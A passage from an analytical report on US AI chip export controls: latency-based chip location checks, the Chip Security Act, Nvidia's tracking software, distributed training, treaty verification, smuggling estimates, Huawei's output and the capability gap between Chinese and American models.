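A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and returns the signed number. The signature proves that this chip answered. Because the number was random, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took.

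No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits the distance. The signal covers the distance twice, so the chip can be no farther away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most ½ × 0.010 seconds × 300,000 kilometers per second away, or 1,500 kilometers. Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 kilometers. The 1,500-kilometer limit is safer, because radio links and some newer cables carry signals at close to the speed of light. The chip is usually much nearer than either limit, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay.

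For example, a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in mainland China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers away. It does not show whether the chip is in Johor or Jakarta. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. The method therefore works best with many landmark servers close to the chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports limits of 79 kilometers for chips near a dense group of landmarks and 298 kilometers for chips farther from one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

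A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply proves almost nothing, since a chip in Johor with a poor connection looks the same as a chip in Shenzhen. Officials should therefore treat slow or missing replies as a reason to investigate, though there may be many of them. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former senior BIS agent named Dunlap warned that false alarms would waste the agency's time, and called paperwork and visits "more realistic".

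The checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to write the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. For comparison, $12.5 million is about the price of 14 eight-chip H200 servers on China's unofficial market. A skilled adversary could defeat the checks, perhaps by gaining control of a landmark server. But supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation argue in *The Chip Security Act* that the checks are a strong deterrent because a large project would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips.

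Chips cannot respond while in a crate or warehouse, so the checks start only after installation. The checks also don't reveal who is using a chip or for what. A chip in Johor could pass every check while training a model for a company in Hangzhou. Detecting that would require an audit of how much computing power the data center supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald list such audits as a new method of medium effectiveness.

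### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on March 26, 2026. Eastland reported that negotiators cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defense package, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, but Congress still had to pass the package.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism is meant to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. The department could choose timing checks, but it could also settle for periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so the bill could become law without any chip ever having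 to respond to a landmark server. A July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives 2025, *Chip Security Act*) would also have accepted certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips.

Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it. The 2025 draft stated that it did not direct the department to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Under the bill, officials could discover a diverted cluster but have no technical means of stopping the training run. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to have a license to operate and to verify that license.

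Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, makes a good point about the word "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors will come can prepare for them, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The bill does not forbid this, and the department could require it in its regulations.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but by then the company was already offering software that could report which country a chip was in.

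That software, Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. On November 30, three days before chief executive Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require the program for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program supports Nvidia's last three generations of data center chips. It can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only for the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can't do this for the older H100 and H200, though researchers have tested a basic version of the timing method on H100s.

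Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, the most powerful Blackwell chips, they would have about half the computing power of the New Carlisle site. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will inspect some sites in person but has announced no penalties for customers that refuse. Nvidia has not given a start date either. It would be checking customers whose orders it wants, so BIS has a reason to see the raw data.

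### One training run at several sites

Most of these methods cover one building at a time, and a developer can train a model in several buildings at once. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen American sites, linked by long-distance fiber, without adding much time or cost. Companies large enough for such a run own or lease very fast private connections, but a developer that rents small sites from separate landlords usually has only ordinary internet links.

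Training a model across several sites is difficult because of the amount of data they must exchange. In ordinary training, all the chips work on different pieces of text, then combine their proposed changes to the weights before the next step. If a model has 400 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, and the developer wants 100,000 steps in 100 days, each step can take 86 seconds. Each site would have to send about 800 gigabytes in that time, or roughly 74 gigabits a second continuously.

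In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine the results. If the sites did this every 100 steps, the example would need less than one gigabit a second, which many offices have. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the computation is wasted, and the waste tends to grow with the number of sites. In early 2025 the same group matched the quality of its earlier results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, but on models with only a few billion weights.

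The company Prime Intellect tested the approach in 2024 by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet on machines on three continents. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when all the machines were in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind were about a thousandth the size of frontier runs but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier. If both trends held, runs over the internet would catch up in about five years. That is a long extrapolation, because growth from a tiny base is easy and later growth requires many more chips.

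A threshold that applied to each building separately would become weaker as these methods improve. BIS anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together, so splitting a run does not remove the need for a license. But a split run is harder to detect. If a Chinese developer spread a run of 10²⁶ operations over dozens of sites below the threshold, each landlord would see only an ordinary tenant with a few hundred chips. Satellites would not pick out the buildings, and every chip would pass a location check.

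If a developer splits a training run across several operators' sites, BIS could ask operators to report any restricted-country customer above a much lower limit, then add up each customer's reports. This would work only if the customer used its real name. Splitting a run does not get a developer under the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which counts all the operations used to train a model, but the European Commission has to rely on the developer to report them.

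### Verifying a treaty on training

Several researchers have asked whether the same methods could support an international agreement, such as one that limited the size of training runs. A treaty would require more checking than export controls do, because each side would have to check the other's data centers, including those that run on domestic chips, and know what the chips were computing.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments first test the tools in export enforcement. As a warning, they also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which before 1991 concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and missed Iraq's secret weapons program. The agency then began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities. For AI, that would mean using satellite images and power data to look for undeclared data centers, and comparing the number of chips a country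 has made or bought with the number inspectors can find.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking what the chips at declared sites have done. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would collect a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for training records that explained them. They would then repeat short parts of the training to check the records. If a secret run used 2 percent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This calculation does not hold if the run used unregistered chips.

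Both governments would worry that inspectors might steal their companies' secrets. One proposed solution is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would check compliance with agreed rules without revealing the developer's code or weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a strong version could make location checks unnecessary, since each chip would enforce the rules wherever it was. Both governments would have to trust the processor's design, and neither is likely to accept one that the other built alone.

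Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed six approaches to verifying an AI treaty in 2025, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. They favor using several at once so that the treaty can still be verified if one fails. Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, but a scientist in a closed political system takes a much greater risk by reporting a secret training run than one in California.

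The 2025 report on mechanisms describes the H100's existing protection against software tampering as probably too weak for treaty use, so governments might also have to wait for new chips. The millions of chips already installed would remain useful for training for years, and inspectors would have to count them by hand.

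## Measured effects of the chip controls

No government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so researchers use customs records, company accounts, satellite images and court papers to estimate where the chips are. They broadly agree that most of the computing power is in the United States and that China has roughly a tenth. They are much less sure how China got its share and how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad.

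### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, limited to large clusters, put the shares at about three-quarters for the United States and 15 percent for China in May 2025. The two counts used different methods, so they do not show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

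The controls do not fully explain this distribution. Germany and Japan could import Nvidia chips freely, yet they also have only marginal shares. Epoch AI attributes the American lead largely to the size of US technology companies.

A cluster's location also does not show who uses its chips, because many clusters can be rented, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the computing power Chinese companies could use, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed).

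| How Chinese companies get the computing power | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

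ChinaTalk's total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents falls to about 1.8 million without remote use, or 9 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. That is close to Epoch's estimate of 10 percent, partly because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch. A colleague who worked backward from what Chinese models need for training and use also arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten.

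Remote use is the largest and least certain item. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplied the total to account for those it had not found. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use chips in distant data centers for large training runs, because of the communication delay. That seems wrong for a run inside one building, where the chips exchange data mainly with each other. Moving the training data is a bigger problem, but there are ways around it. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take the models back to China.

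If ChinaTalk is roughly right, more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies is outside China. The controls very likely caused part of this shift abroad, since those companies could not lawfully import the same chips. The November 2026 rule on rented chips targets this overseas computing power, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

### How many chips reached China illegally

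The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate of chip smuggling into China. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, those chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the full range was 1 to 40 percent.

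Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is close to the computing power of the New Carlisle site and about a third of all the computing power in China. At the upper end, China would have smuggled in more computing power than it bought legally and made itself combined.

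Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First, it listed alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations and scaled them up to account for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one handles. The results, about 530,000 and 700,000, overlap a great deal.

Estimating total smuggling from the known cases depends on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases involved 100,000 chips, the total would be a million at 10 percent detection and 125,000 at 80 percent. The Super Micro prosecution and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, also make up about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but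 Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs agencies often record where goods were made instead of where they were last shipped from, which might also explain it.

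The cases outsiders can document are far smaller. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

The timing suggests that smuggling grew as the rules tightened. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen said he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still lawfully buy the H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. However, Epoch AI puts gray-market prices at up to twice the manufacturer's, and buyers cannot count on Nvidia to service a large cluster of smuggled chips.

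### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Because Huawei's chips are slower, its 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

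The 2025 figure is four times the 200,000 maximum that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress that June. Part of the difference may come from foreign components, since Huawei's main 2025 chip contained silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles.

Memory supply now limits Huawei's AI chip production more than anything else. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to their processors fast enough. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

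The effect of the controls shows in the cost of Huawei's largest known site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle. The site could still complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months if its chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. China could therefore do a training run of that size despite the American controls, though few sites could attempt one.

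Running such a cluster well is harder than building it. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. More recently, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are running popular models for users and beginning to train new ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this as open to question.

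### What Chinese companies say about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge partly to having less computing power for training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a month later that serving customers took up most of his team's resources and left little for research.

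In August 2025, a Huawei executive said the opposite, that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. He had an interest in selling Huawei's chips, while the developers had reasons to ask Beijing for more foreign chips and to excuse models that trailed American rivals. DeepSeek's report is the most useful of these statements because it ties the shortage to a specific weakness that outsiders can test.

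### How far Chinese models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

This comparison is between open and closed models, but it is a fairly good proxy for one between China and the United States, because the leading open models were Chinese and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese startup Moonshot. The scores are imprecise, and the intervals for Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overlap. The average gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, but converting points into months adds more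 uncertainty.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attack. AISI warns that its results do not support conclusions about other abilities.

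It also warned that they did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. A later test suggests open models had not yet done so. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

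CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2 on a broader range of tasks and rated it level with GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. Most of these results put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind, but they differ on whether the gap is growing.

### Why a short gap does not settle the question

A gap of a few months between Chinese and American models could mean that the controls failed, or that they kept Chinese developers from catching up or moving ahead. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and the available comparisons have serious flaws, because Chinese developers already trailed before 2022 and American companies have since spent far more on chips.

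Most of the Chinese models in these tests also benefited from lawfully imported chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS restricted them in October 2023. The H800 matched the H100 in arithmetic speed. The companies then bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are slow at training models but very good at running them for users. The controls on the best chips were therefore weak in their first year, and a developer can use a chip for years after buying it.

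The benefit of a chip stockpile shrinks quickly. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a stockpile equal to a tenth of world capacity would make up less than a hundredth two years later if its owner added no chips. The controls could therefore have a larger effect on models trained in 2027 than on those trained in 2026.

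Techniques spread more easily than chips. Chinese developers read published research, share their own and can distill American models by training on their answers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which was released six months earlier and took about 86 times as much computation. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but the difference would still be wide even if the figure were far off. Once one developer has paid for an expensive training run, others can follow at lower cost, so a developer with far fewer chips can still build models that are nearly as capable.

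This also limits what the rental threshold can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A company at the November rule's limit could perform that many in a little over five months.

A country whose models matched the best on benchmarks could still lack the chips to serve many customers. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip shortage would explain part of that gap, but so would free open-weight models and low prices. The low prices are, if anything, evidence against a severe shortage, since a company very short of computing power would be expected to charge more. AISI calculated that a long hacking test cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

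### Whether the controls slow China

An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that the controls are working and should stay. It predicts that China's chip shortage will worsen as demand for computing rises, and that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips alone would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies have access to in total, at home and abroad.

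The production figures support this position better than the benchmark scores do. It would be hard to defend if the gap stayed at a few months through the next generations of models, after the stockpiles had run out and rentals abroad had been brought under control. Beijing's delays in admitting licensed H200s also complicate it, because American law did not keep those chips out.

### Whether they build up Huawei

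Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the controls a failure that spurred Chinese competitors to develop faster. Nvidia loses sales to the controls, but people without that interest make the same argument. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that China may not need to match Nvidia's individual chips if it can connect enough weaker ones into one system. Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year. Epoch AI doubts that these systems will perform as well as the chips' combined speed implies, because data moving between distant chips must share crowded connections.

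Epoch AI accepts that when developers cannot get Nvidia chips, they have to work on Huawei's, and their complaints help Huawei fix its software. It found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper. Some of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls, since it was selling AI chips before 2022 and Beijing has promoted domestic suppliers for years.

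American restrictions on finished chips give Huawei customers, but restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines keep it from supplying them. If Huawei's output falls once its foreign memory runs out, the extra demand will have done little for it. The argument that the controls help Chinese chipmakers would also be weaker if Chinese developers returned to Nvidia whenever they could, and Epoch AI expected them to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. The strongest evidence for the argument would be a leading Chinese model trained entirely on chips with Chinese silicon and memory.

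### What American companies and alliances lose

Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the license requirement of April 2025. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock it could not sell. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, it sold no H20s in China, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, equal to about 12 percent of its $33.8 billion in data center computing revenue. Data center computing revenue was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

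Nvidia's losses are real, but it is hard to tell how much of them the controls caused. China caused part of the later losses by telling companies to stop buying the H20. Nvidia also resold about $650 million worth of H20s to customers elsewhere. It still makes a sale when a chip is later smuggled, or when a chip goes to a Malaysian data center that serves ByteDance. If Nvidia could have sold its whole output elsewhere, the controls would have cost it little in the short run. The claim of heavy losses would be stronger if factories had stood idle for lack of Chinese orders.

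No one has measured the loss of trust that Microsoft's Brad Smith warned of, and buyers' choices so far give his warning limited support. The UAE and Malaysia both stayed with American chips, though they had few alternatives. If Huawei has chips to spare for export, a better test will be whether governments that could still buy from Nvidia choose Huawei instead.
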